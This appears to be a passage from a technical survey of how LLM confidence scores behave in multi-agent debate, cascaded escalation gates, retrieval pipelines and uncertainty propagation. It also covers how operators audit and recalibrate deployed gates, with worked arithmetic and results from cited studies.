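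Two well-calibrated debaters with different information could occasionally both put their chance of winning above 75%, so Prasad and Nguyen go slightly too far in calling this a logical impossibility. The debaters did have different information, because each gave its estimate before reading the opponent's speech from the same round. Well-calibrated debaters couldn't both be optimistic on average, though, so the average estimates are better evidence of overconfidence than the share of debates in which both estimates exceeded 75%.

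The experiment instructed models to defend a side and measured their confidence in winning. An agent that only has to find the right answer may behave differently. The models tested included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and newer ones may give different results.

Evidence from cooperative discussions is thinner and points both ways. In one example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent discussing spiders went from the right answer with 0.63 confidence to the wrong one with 0.80 confidence in three rounds. In a larger experiment, Qu, Fu and Hu (*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, 2026) found that models that changed their answer were slightly less confident when their peers all agreed than when the peers were split. Agents can also be overconfident before they interact. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), average confidence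 initially exceeded accuracy in all four groups of agents, although the researchers had picked statements on which the agents were likely to disagree, which probably lowered accuracy.

### Switching to the majority's answer

An agent may change its answer because a peer seems sure or simply because several peers agree. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) separated the two effects with groups of open models on multiple-choice questions. Each agent saw how many peers had chosen each option, without any arguments, and in some runs it also saw the peers' average confidence. Showing the confidence did not change how often a group settled on a confident wrong answer. But earlier studies reviewed by Qu and colleagues found that models follow peers who appear more confident. An average for the whole panel may have less influence than a score attached to one agent's answer.

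Agreement alone has a large effect. Qu and colleagues had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then asked again after showing each model the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. In the split condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: split peers | Right answers abandoned: all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed: split peers | Wrong answers fixed: all peers right |
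|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with a split panel, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful switches by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised useful ones by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. The split baseline exaggerates the contrast because the right answer already has the most votes, so moving to six wrong peers is a bigger change than moving to six right ones. With unanimous panels, models switched from right to wrong 62.9% of the time and from wrong to right 51.5% of the time. Three of the four models were still easier to mislead, and Qwen followed almost any unanimous panel. Qu and colleagues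 acknowledge that some of the remaining gap must come from difficulty, since the questions a model gets wrong at first are harder.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful switches only when all the peers were wrong. Adding a final reflection step made the models less willing to change any answer, right or wrong.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found much less conformity than Qu and colleagues did. Twelve open models answered questions from nine tasks after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% when they reasoned first. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, conformed in 40.8% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 16.9%. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because Qu and colleagues counted only answers that were right at first and asked each model to reconsider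 them. An operator would have to measure conformity with the models and prompts in use.

Group labels also affected conformity, which rose to 16.7% when the wrong peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even arbitrary "blue" and "green" groups had an effect. Adding one peer with the right answer sharply reduces conformity in people, but it did not help here. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.4% with a correct peer from the same group and 21.4% with one from the other group. Having the model reason before answering removed most of these effects.

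*CONCAT* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models resist their peers more when their first answers are confident, and that larger models conform less. Other agents therefore have difficulty correcting a confident error, and its confidence score also gives it extra weight in the final vote.

### Why agents can't filter out their own bad revisions

Hu shows why it is difficult for a system to keep useful changes of answer while blocking harmful ones. A change can lose a right answer only if the first answer was right, so the system needs to know whether the first answer was right to decide whether to block the change. A filter that relies on the model's own signals is therefore limited by how well those signals identify right answers, as is every gate on a confidence score.

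Across six model families, the best of these signals had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.89. A confidence gate that blocked about 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the useful ones. A classifier based on the model's stated reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46.

A group's consensus depends on how many agents are right at the start. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, and groups that started mostly wrong reached it 0% to 32% of the time. Hu's model puts the turning point at about 36% to 39% of agents right, close to what the experiments found. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77%. When only a minority was right, the group sided with the majority in 71% to 100% of cases, though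 there were only 5 to 21 such cases per setting. Hu estimates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent these failures.

The argument covers only what a model's own signals can reveal. A document, a calculator or a program that checks the answer adds outside information, as do peers that make different mistakes. Hu found that models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when a panel was unanimously wrong as when it was mixed. Hu's panels gave no reasons, whereas agents in a real debate can point out a specific error, so the experiments measure the pressure to agree but not the other effects of discussion.

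### What discussion adds to a vote

A group of agents can be more accurate than one agent even without discussion, because a vote cancels some mistakes. To show that discussion helps, a study has to compare debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) made this comparison and found that majority voting accounted for most of the gains. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tests was 72.1% for a single agent and 76.9% for a majority vote with no discussion. A second model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 72.4%.

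Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, compared five rounds of debate among five copies of a model with a vote on their first answers. Debate was less accurate than the vote in 11 of 16 combinations of model and test set. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also used groups of different models, and debate lowered accuracy in every group on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), however, cites work in which debate beat repeated sampling at some budgets and lost at others.

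*Debate or Vote* explains the weak results with a model. Suppose an agent's belief is a tally of ten earlier votes, six of them for the right answer, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads the answers of five agents with the same belief, three of which are right on average, and adds them to its tally. The right answer now has an average of 9 votes out of 15, which is still 0.6. Discussion may bring the agents closer together, but on average it doesn't make them right more often.

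Real agents also read each other's reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this model alongside a Bayesian one in which debate can beat the first vote under certain conditions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) points out that the gain has to come from questions where some agent has the right answer and the majority doesn't. Zhu and colleagues tried to create more of these cases by sampling ten first answers and starting the debate from the five that differed most. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91%. Debate then beat the majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it used twice as many first answers as the vote did.

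Confidence could also break the balance in the tally model. Suppose each vote counts in proportion to its confidence, and right answers average 0.9 while wrong ones average 0.6. The right answer's share is then 8.7 out of 13.9, or 0.63. If wrong answers average 0.9 and right ones 0.6, its share is 7.8 out of 13.6, or 0.57. Zhu and colleagues prove that debate moves agents towards the right answer on average if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. That condition may fail for questions with a popular misconception.

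### Sharing confidence that agents can use

Sharing confidence between agents helps only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and the agents respond to them. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) was an early test of both conditions. Three copies of Mistral 7B debated for three rounds, and the system shared each agent's token-based confidence either as a number in the prompt or by increasing the model's attention to the words of confident agents. Average accuracy was 53% without confidence and at most 55% with it. Replacing the scores with perfect ones, high for right answers and low for wrong ones, raised accuracy to 67% with attention scaling but only 57% with numbers in the prompt.

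ConfMAD also puts the scores in the prompt, with an instruction to pay special attention to them, and reports larger gains. Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. The table shows the MMLU accuracy of the GPT-4o-mini and Llama pair, with calibrated token probabilities as the confidence scores.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | System's answer |
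|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 76.3% | 82.0% | |
| After debate without confidence | 79.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| After debate with confidence | 81.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% |

Debate without confidence lowered the stronger model's accuracy by 5 points, and sharing confidence more than reversed the loss. Sharing confidence also made the system's answer 5 points more accurate. Without confidence, the system picks at random when the two agents disagree, so its accuracy is the average of theirs. With confidence, better revisions during the discussion raised that average by about 4 points, and choosing the more confident agent's answer added about 1. The whole system was only 1.3 points more accurate than Llama alone.

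Confidence scores helped the other pair on the same test, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, only after calibration. The pair reached 80.5% without confidence scores, 80.1% with raw token probabilities, and 83.5% when those probabilities were adjusted by Platt scaling, the curve fitting described earlier for relevance scores. Lin and Hooi also counted how often the right agent was the more confident one when the two disagreed. With raw scores, this fell from 61% of cases at first to 27% after one round of discussion, so choosing the more confident agent at that point would have been worse than choosing at random. With Platt scaling, the figures were 67% and 57%.

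Calibration did not always help. On competition mathematics with Llama, raw stated confidence scored 73.0%, while calibrated versions scored 72.5% and 72.0%. On BIGGSM, a set of hard arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone scored 76.0%, higher than any debate it took part in.

Zhu and colleagues trained the agents to use confidence instead of only telling them about it. They used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for a right answer and one for confidence that matched the outcome, so agents learned to state their own confidence and to weigh that of others. Trained agents beat the majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. The majority vote came from untrained models, so some of that gain may reflect better answers from the extra training. To test this, the researchers trained other agents only to pick the best answer from the group, with no reward for confidence.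 Starting from the same kind of diverse first answers, the agents trained on confidence did better than these in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. Both models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters. All the agents in a debate were copies of one model, so the learned confidence scale may not carry over to a group of different models.

### One confidence score for the group

A gate placed after a debate needs a confidence score for the group's answer, even if the debate makes that answer right more often. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) proposes a way to compute one for two agents and one round of discussion. The method first calibrates each agent's scores on a small labelled sample. Each agent then keeps its original answer unless the log-odds of its confidence rose by more than a learned threshold during the discussion.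 For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 adds 0.69 to the log-odds, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

The system next combines the two remaining confidences, c₁ and c₂. If the agents agree, it adds their log-odds and converts the sum back to a probability:

c = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1−c₁)(1−c₂))

If two agents disagree, the system keeps the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger. With confidences of 0.80 and 0.70, the combined confidence is 0.90 if they agree and 0.63 if they disagree.

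The formula treats the agents as independent sources, but they are not independent after reading each other's reasons. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount w, fitted on labelled data. The best w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median was 0.65, which lowers the 0.90 in the example to 0.81. For the main method, the discount cut expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It doesn't change which answer is chosen and barely changes how questions rank by confidence, so it helps a gate that escalates below a fixed threshold but not one that escalates a fixed share of questions.

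Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks. The table shows the change in weighted F1, in points, compared with the better agent alone. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the answer categories, giving more weight to common ones. They also implemented ConfMAD. The confidences are token probabilities.

| Task | Ordinary debate | ConfMAD | Gate and combined confidence |
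|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | −4.8 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Stance detection (VAST) | −6.0 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| Stance detection (EZStance) | −8.2 | −7.9 | −0.3 |
| Hate speech (HatEval) | −3.3 | −3.4 | +1.6 |
| College exam questions (MMLU) | +4.4 | +4.1 | +1.9 |

ConfMAD did about as well here as debate without confidence signals, so the gains Lin and Hooi measured may depend on their models or tasks. A two-agent version of DebUnc lost 20 points on BoolQ. The new method mostly avoided the losses by letting agents keep their first answers, but it also gave up more than half of the gain on MMLU.

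The advantage of Elahi and colleagues' method was in its confidence score. They measured how accurate the remaining answers were as the system discarded its least confident ones. Averaged over all discard rates, the method beat debate limited to disagreements by a median of 2.4 points with token probabilities and 2.2 with stated confidence.

The method still depends on the first calibration step. If one agent is wrong with confidence 0.99 and the other is right with confidence 0.70, the wrong answer wins with a combined confidence of 0.98, or 0.92 after the discount. Elahi and colleagues suggest extending the formula to more agents but did not test this. Three agents that agree at 0.80 would get a combined confidence of 0.98 without the discount and 0.94 with it. If they agree on a wrong answer because they all made the same mistake before the discussion, or because two of them conformed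 to the third, that answer would pass a gate at 0.90 with or without the discount.

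## How confidence errors combine across several gates

A confidence error can also spread through a pipeline in which no agents exchange messages, because each gate determines what the next one receives. Take the question about the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature again, in a pipeline with a retrieval gate, a document filter and an escalation gate. Answering from memory, the small model gives "Upton Sinclair" a probability of 0.70, "Sinclair Lewis" 0.20 and a third name 0.10. Both confidence gates have a threshold of 0.8. As before, assume that the model copies the answer from a document in the prompt 80% of the time and otherwise answers from memory.

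| What happens | Score at the retrieval gate | Document admitted | Answer at the escalation gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the scores work | 0.70 | page on Sinclair Lewis | Sinclair Lewis, 0.84 | right, kept |
| The memory score is too high | 0.90 | none (no search) | Upton Sinclair, 0.90 | wrong, kept |
| The filter admits only a false page | 0.70 | page crediting Upton Sinclair | Upton Sinclair, 0.94 | wrong, kept |
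| The filter rejects every page | 0.70 | none | Upton Sinclair, 0.70 | escalated |

In the second row, one bad score passes two gates because both use the same score. Such scores are common. In the retrieval test by Sah and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stated an average confidence of 0.85, but its exact-match rate was 0.36. Exact match is a strict measure because it rejects right answers in different words.

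In the third row, the retrieval gate works correctly, but the filter's mistake then disables the escalation gate. The last row shows that the pipeline would have done better if the search had found nothing. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this a boundary problem, in which a score's meaning can change as it moves between components. Here, 0.70 measured the model's memory, while 0.94 mostly measured its tendency to copy a page.

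### The arithmetic of stacked gates

Suppose 1,000 wrong answers pass through three gates and each gate misses 40% of them. If the misses are independent, the first gate leaves 400 errors, the second 160 and the third 64, or 6.4% of the original errors.

Suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to all three gates, and that each gate misses 40% of errors overall. Out of 1,000 errors, each gate misses the 300 invisible ones and 100 of the other 700, or one in seven. If the gates miss visible errors independently, the share of all errors that pass every gate is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or about 30.2%.

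| Gates | Errors missed, independent | Errors missed, 30% invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 30.0% |

The two pipelines look identical to an operator who tests each gate separately. But the second gate misses 40% of the errors that the first one missed if the gates are independent, and 79% if they share the blind spot. Better gates with the same blind spot hardly help either. If each gate missed 35% of errors instead of 40%, the share missed by all three would fall from 6.4% to 4.3% with independent gates, but only from 30.2% to 30.0% with the shared blind spot.

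A popular misconception could be invisible to every gate, because the small model, the web pages and the large model may all share it.

Extra gates also flag more correct answers. If each of three gates independently flags 15% of correct answers, together they flag 39%. A third gate could therefore add searches and escalations while catching almost no additional errors.

### Scores that lose their calibration after an earlier gate

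A score calibrated on all questions can be wrong for the questions that reach a later gate. Suppose an operator runs retrieval on every question in a tuning sample and finds 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9, of which 900 are right. In use, the retrieval gate first removes the questions that the model answers confidently from memory:

| Questions | Answers scored 0.9 | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
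| Memory score high, no search in use | 600 | 576 | 96% |
| Memory score low, search in use | 400 | 324 | 81% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Only the 400 questions in the second row get an answer with documents, so a score of 0.9 now corresponds to 81% accuracy. The gate accepts 76 wrong answers instead of the 40 the operator expects, although neither the model nor the incoming questions have changed.

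This happens because the earlier gate used information that the later score lacks. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lost in the Funnel* that a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if, among items with the same score, survival is independent of the outcome. A threshold on the score itself meets this condition. For example, the 1,000 answers above would all pass a 0.8 threshold on the same score, and 90% of them would still be right.

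Somani and colleagues measured the effect in Microsoft's search advertising, where a model scores each ad's relevance to a query and a filter removes some ads before an auction. Expected calibration error (ECE) in two regions was 1.56 and 1.85 points before the filter and 7.84 and 8.09 points after it, although the model had not changed. Nearly all of the added error arose among ads with similar scores, where the filter kept ads that were less relevant than their scores implied. Refitting the scores on about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filter cut the ECE to 3.14 and 2.34 points.

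The direction of the error depends on the filter. In a simulation with public advertising data, Somani and colleagues gave a filter information that the score lacked. Keeping the ads with the highest predicted chance of a purchase made the scores 6.8 points too low on average, and keeping those with the lowest made them 7.7 points too high. The simulation did not test language model answers, but the proof applies to any score. So an operator can't assume that an earlier gate makes the later ones safer.

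The remedy is to tune each gate on the questions that reach it, which takes more labels. If 40% of questions reach the second gate, 500 labelled examples leave 200 for tuning it. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies when an operator can use the same examples at several stages. Its application is inventory planning, but there too the earlier thresholds determine which cases reach later stages. If the later score was fixed in advance, reuse is valid once the operator drops the examples whose scores became the earlier thresholds. If the later score was refitted on the reused examples, it can fit them unusually well, and in the worst case no finite threshold based only on those examples carries a guarantee. A fresh sample for each stage avoids this. In the paper's three-stage simulation, fresh samples gave a joint success rate of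 81.98% against a target of 81.82%.

### Misleading text that prevents an escalation

False documents can also make a gate fail on a question it handled correctly without them, as in the third row of the first table. Suppose 100 wrong answers reach the escalation gate and, without documents, it escalates 60 of them. The large model corrects 65% of those, or 39. False documents raise the small model's confidence, so the gate escalates only 20, and the large model corrects 13.

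More corrections are lost if the large model receives the same documents. If the documents cut its success rate on these questions to 30%, it corrects only 6. Of the 33 lost corrections, 26 are due to questions that were not escalated and 7 to the large model's errors. Sending the large model the questions without the documents would recover at most those 7.

No study seems to have measured this whole chain, although one may exist. The nearest experiments each cover part of it. Yigit-Sert showed that false passages turn right answers into assertive wrong ones, but the experiment had no gate. A full test would run the same questions with accurate and with false documents, then count the escalations that disappeared and the answers the large model would have corrected.

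Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, tested two gates in sequence. The first is a retrieval gate like the one in the example, and the second applies a separate threshold to the answer with documents. If neither answer passes, the system declines to answer instead of escalating to a larger model. The paper also doesn't report separate results for questions where the documents were misleading.

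One method chooses the two thresholds together rather than one after the other. For each pair on a grid, it counts the errors among the answers the whole system returns and uses a binomial test to check whether the true error rate is below the target. Of the pairs that pass, it picks the one that returns the most answers. Because the test uses final errors, it counts any suppressed rejections in the tuning sample. If false documents become more common after tuning, the guarantee no longer applies.

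Joint tuning can accept thresholds that separate tuning would reject. For example, suppose the first gate returns 500 answers with 20 errors and the second returns 200 with 30. The overall error rate is 7.1%, which meets a 10% target, but the second gate's 15% error rate would fail that target if the gate were tuned separately. Jia and colleagues found that separate tuning often left no usable threshold when the target was strict. On TriviaQA, with two 3-billion-parameter models, joint tuning exceeded its target error rate in fewer than 10% of random splits, as intended. However, under joint tuning, users whose questions needed documents can get a much higher error rate than the target suggests.

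*CascadeFilter* (2026) also picks two thresholds together using one labelled sample. Its cascade sorts records with two small-model stages and a final "oracle". The oracle supplies the labels, so the tuning can't detect mistakes that the small models share with the oracle.

### Carrying uncertainty from one step to the next

Instead of scoring only the last answer, a system can combine the uncertainty of every step that led to it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, do this for agents that alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results. If step i has uncertainty Uᵢ and weight Wᵢ, the uncertainty of the whole run of N steps is

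U = √( (1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)² )

Suppose an agent takes a doubtful first step with an uncertainty of 0.6, then two confident ones at 0.1. The last step alone gives an uncertainty of 0.1. The formula, a root mean square of the weighted uncertainties, gives 0.36 when every weight is 1 and 0.70 when the first step's weight is doubled. The weights depend on how far each step strays from the question and how badly the search results match the action. A small statistical model, trained on labelled examples, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off.

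On StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B, SAUP reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.599 for semantic entropy and 0.584 for the same formula with equal weights. Unlearned weights taken directly from the distances gave 0.755, so most of the gain came from information other than the model's confidence. But with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, SAUP scored 0.778, slightly below the 0.782 for equal weights.

The formula can't correct for uncertainty estimates that are too low. If a wrong first step has an uncertainty of 0.1, like the others, doubling its weight only raises the total from 0.10 to 0.14. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes accurate uncertainty estimates at each step.

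Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty of a step into two parts. For the second of two steps, the entropy is

H(y₂) = H(y₂ | y₁) + I(y₂; y₁)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once the first step is known, and the second is the uncertainty inherited from the first step. Suppose an agent opens the page on Sinclair Lewis half the time and the page on Upton Sinclair the other half, then always names the person on the page. The first term is zero, so the answer looks certain in any single run. The second term is log 2, or about 0.69, which shows that the answer depends on which page the agent opened. But if the correct answer is Sinclair Lewis and the agent always opens the page on Upton Sinclair, both terms are zero even though the answer is wrong.

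UProp estimates the inherited part of the uncertainty from ten complete runs with ten samples at each step, so a five-step task takes about 500 generations. Across five models, its average AUROC was 0.771 on tasks in a Linux system and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.748 and 0.593 for the best simpler score. Removing the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. After the first few steps, inherited uncertainty made up most of the total.

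Both methods did much worse in a later comparison in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One agent formed a view from private evidence and passed it to a second agent, which then received further evidence. The table shows the AUROC of each method's uncertainty for the final answer.

| Method | BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | BoolQ, Mistral 7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
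| UProp | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AUQ | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| LProp | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The comparison favours LProp, which Shi and colleagues trained for this kind of handoff, whereas SAUP and UProp were designed for one agent's complete run. Still, a method's AUROC in its own paper is a poor guide to how well it will perform in a different pipeline.

LProp passes on the candidate answers with their probabilities and some of the model's internal state, instead of a single score. A second agent that receives only "Upton Sinclair, 0.70" can doubt the answer but has no alternative to replace it with. If it also receives "Sinclair Lewis, 0.30", it can revise both probabilities. In the simplest version of the update, new evidence multiplies each probability by e to the power of a learned adjustment, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. An adjustment of 1.5 in favour of Lewis would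 raise that answer from 0.30 to 0.66. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, the final answers had an F1 of 0.831, compared with 0.787 for the best competing method. But the candidate list is fixed at the handoff, so later agents can't select a right answer that the first agent never considered. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026; first released in October 2025) addresses the problem that repeated samples are often based on the same documents. Its method, R²C, is for systems that search several times while reasoning. R²C takes the system's original run, picks a random step and changes it in one of three ways: it rewords the search query, tells the model to treat the documents so far as unhelpful and search again, or has the model check its final answer against the evidence. The system then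 continues from that point to a new answer. R²C does this ten times, and the confidence is the share of new answers that match the original.

Soudani and colleagues tested five systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, with 500 questions from each of three datasets. R²C had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.767 for P(True), 0.743 for rerunning the system from scratch and 0.575 for semantic entropy. It was the best method in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. Its runs retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for plain reruns, which probably explains part of the gain. R²C needed about three runs to match the other methods' results with ten.

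A false page that appears in only some of R²C's runs will lower the confidence, so R²C could restore some of the escalations that false documents suppress. Soudani and colleagues did not test this, and it would not work if most pages on the subject repeated the same mistake.

R²C's value for abstaining is less clear. On average, its decisions to answer or decline were right 80.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the next best method. On MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, they were right 87.4% of the time, but the systems answered so few of those questions correctly that declining every one would have scored about 87.2%. The score was more useful for choosing between systems. Picking the answer with the most support from R²C gave 39.9% exact matches, compared with 33.0% for the best single system and 47.4% for always picking a correct answer when one was available.

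### Wrong answers that are stored and reused

Caching can also preserve a gate's errors. Suppose an operator caches the answers that a gate keeps, so that repeated questions don't need another model run. In the earlier cascade example, 80 of the 760 kept answers were wrong. Anyone who asks one of those 80 questions again gets the same wrong answer, because the cache replies before any model or gate runs. Caching doesn't necessarily raise the average error rate, but raising the threshold or improving the document collection doesn't change answers already stored. Storing each answer's score with it would let the operator delete the ones that a new threshold rejects.

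Agent memory adds another problem because a stored answer enters later prompts, where it can act like a retrieved page. Shi and colleagues argue that if an agent passes on a conclusion without its uncertainty, later steps may treat a guess as an established fact. They also warn that stored notes can become outdated or contradict each other. One method they compare, AUQ, keeps the agent's confidence and an explanation in memory and prompts the agent to reflect before acting. AUQ worked fairly well with Qwen3-8B, but with Mistral 7B its AUROC was 0.42 on BoolQ and 0.40 on StrategyQA, so wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. Keeping a score in memory therefore doesn't help if the score was already bad. The experiment did not isolate the effect of memory, so it can't show how many errors came from stored notes.

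Confident errors can also spread through training data. If a developer trains a new model on answers that passed a gate, those answers will include the first model's confident errors, because these are the only wrong answers the gate lets through. The new model may then repeat them with high confidence, and a gate on its scores would miss them again. This follows from how the gate selects answers, but how often it happens in practice is an open question.

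## Auditing and recalibrating a deployed gate

An operator can run any of these systems for months without noticing that its confident errors have increased, because the figures on a typical dashboard don't depend on whether answers are right. The escalation rate is the share of scores below the threshold, the bill depends on the escalation rate, and average confidence is calculated from the scores alone. Suppose a gate keeps 800 of every 1,000 answers and the error rate among them rises from 4% to 8%. The number of wrong answers that pass the gate doubles from 32 to 64, but if the distribution of scores hasn't changed, all three figures stay the same.

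Even when average confidence falls, it can fall far less than accuracy. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B as a decision model of the same kind as Jev. The model's accuracy fell from 73.3% on familiar tasks to 27.6% on sorting financial news into 20 topics, and its ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.582. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its average confidence fell only from about 0.91 to 0.86.

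### Labelling a sample of kept answers

The operator can find these errors with an audit, in which people mark a random sample of kept answers right or wrong. The sample has to be random because users mostly complain about errors they can recognise.

The number of labels depends on how large a rise the operator wants to detect. For a rise from p₀ to p₁, the usual approximation is

n = ( z_α·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1−p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

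For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, so detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% takes about 190 labels. The operator would raise an alarm at 13 or more errors. This happens in 4.3% of audits if the true rate is still 4%, and in 76% if it has risen to 8%. Power falls slightly short of 80% because errors come in whole numbers. About 210 labels with an alarm at 14 or more errors would reach it. A weekly audit of 190 labels would raise about two false alarms a year and would catch the rise within two weeks 94% of the time.

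Smaller changes take many more labels to detect, about 680 for a rise from 4% to 6%. These sample sizes assume the original 4% is known exactly. If it was estimated from an earlier sample of the same size, detecting a rise to 8% takes about 435 labels in each sample.

If an audit of n labels finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 labels, the bound is 0.99%. One error among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

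An overall sample can miss a serious failure on a rare kind of question. If one language makes up 5% of kept answers and its error rate jumps from 4% to 40%, the overall rate rises only to 5.8%, and an audit of 190 would miss this about two-thirds of the time. An operator who cares about that language has to sample it separately.

### A stronger model as the auditor

An operator can send the sample to the large model and count disagreements instead of paying people to label it. This costs no more than escalating the same questions, but it misses errors that both models make.

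Suppose a gate keeps 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong, and the large model from the earlier example with shared errors checks them. The large model is wrong on 35% of the questions the small model misses, or 28 of the 80. If it gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those 28, the average matching rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM, about 17 errors will look like agreement and it will dispute only the other 63. It will also dispute about 34 right answers, because it is wrong on 3.75% of the questions the small model gets right. People who check only the disputed answers will confirm 63 errors and report an error rate of 6.3% instead of 8%.

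The undercount can be much worse for the errors that a gate keeps. The three language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, so as auditors they would have disputed only 4% of them. If Jev was actually wrong in all of those cases, the audit would have measured a true error rate of 8% as 0.3%.

If the large model misses a constant share of errors, the operator can still see when errors increase. The dangerous case is a new kind of error that both models make, such as one copied from a false page that both read.

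A small set of human labels can correct the undercount. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to compare confidence scores, and the same arithmetic works for error rates. Suppose the large model disputes 7% of 5,000 kept answers. People label a separate 200 kept answers and find 16 errors. The large model disputes 14 of those 200, of which 12 are wrong and 2 are right. The correction is (16 − 14)/200, or 1 percentage point, which raises the estimate to 8%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the 200 human labels alone, a reduction that would otherwise take about 250 more human labels. If the large model shared nearly all of the errors, it would add almost nothing.

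### Temperature and Platt scaling

After an audit finds too many errors, the operator can set a new threshold or recalibrate the scores. The two most common recalibration formulas work on the log-odds of a score, z = log(p/(1−p)). *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives them in this form:

Temperature scaling: p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Platt scaling: p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

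The operator chooses T, or a and b, to maximise the likelihood of the labelled outcomes under the new scores. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. In Platt scaling, a corresponds to 1/T, and b shifts all the log-odds by the same amount.

| Original score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

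Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, which matters for small models that are nearly certain and mostly wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models on two tasks. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.030. If temperature scaling had pushed all the scores down to 0.5, an ECE of 0.262 would imply an accuracy of about 24%, close to chance with four options. Platt scaling could reduce the ECE further because its intercept, b, can move scores below 0.5.

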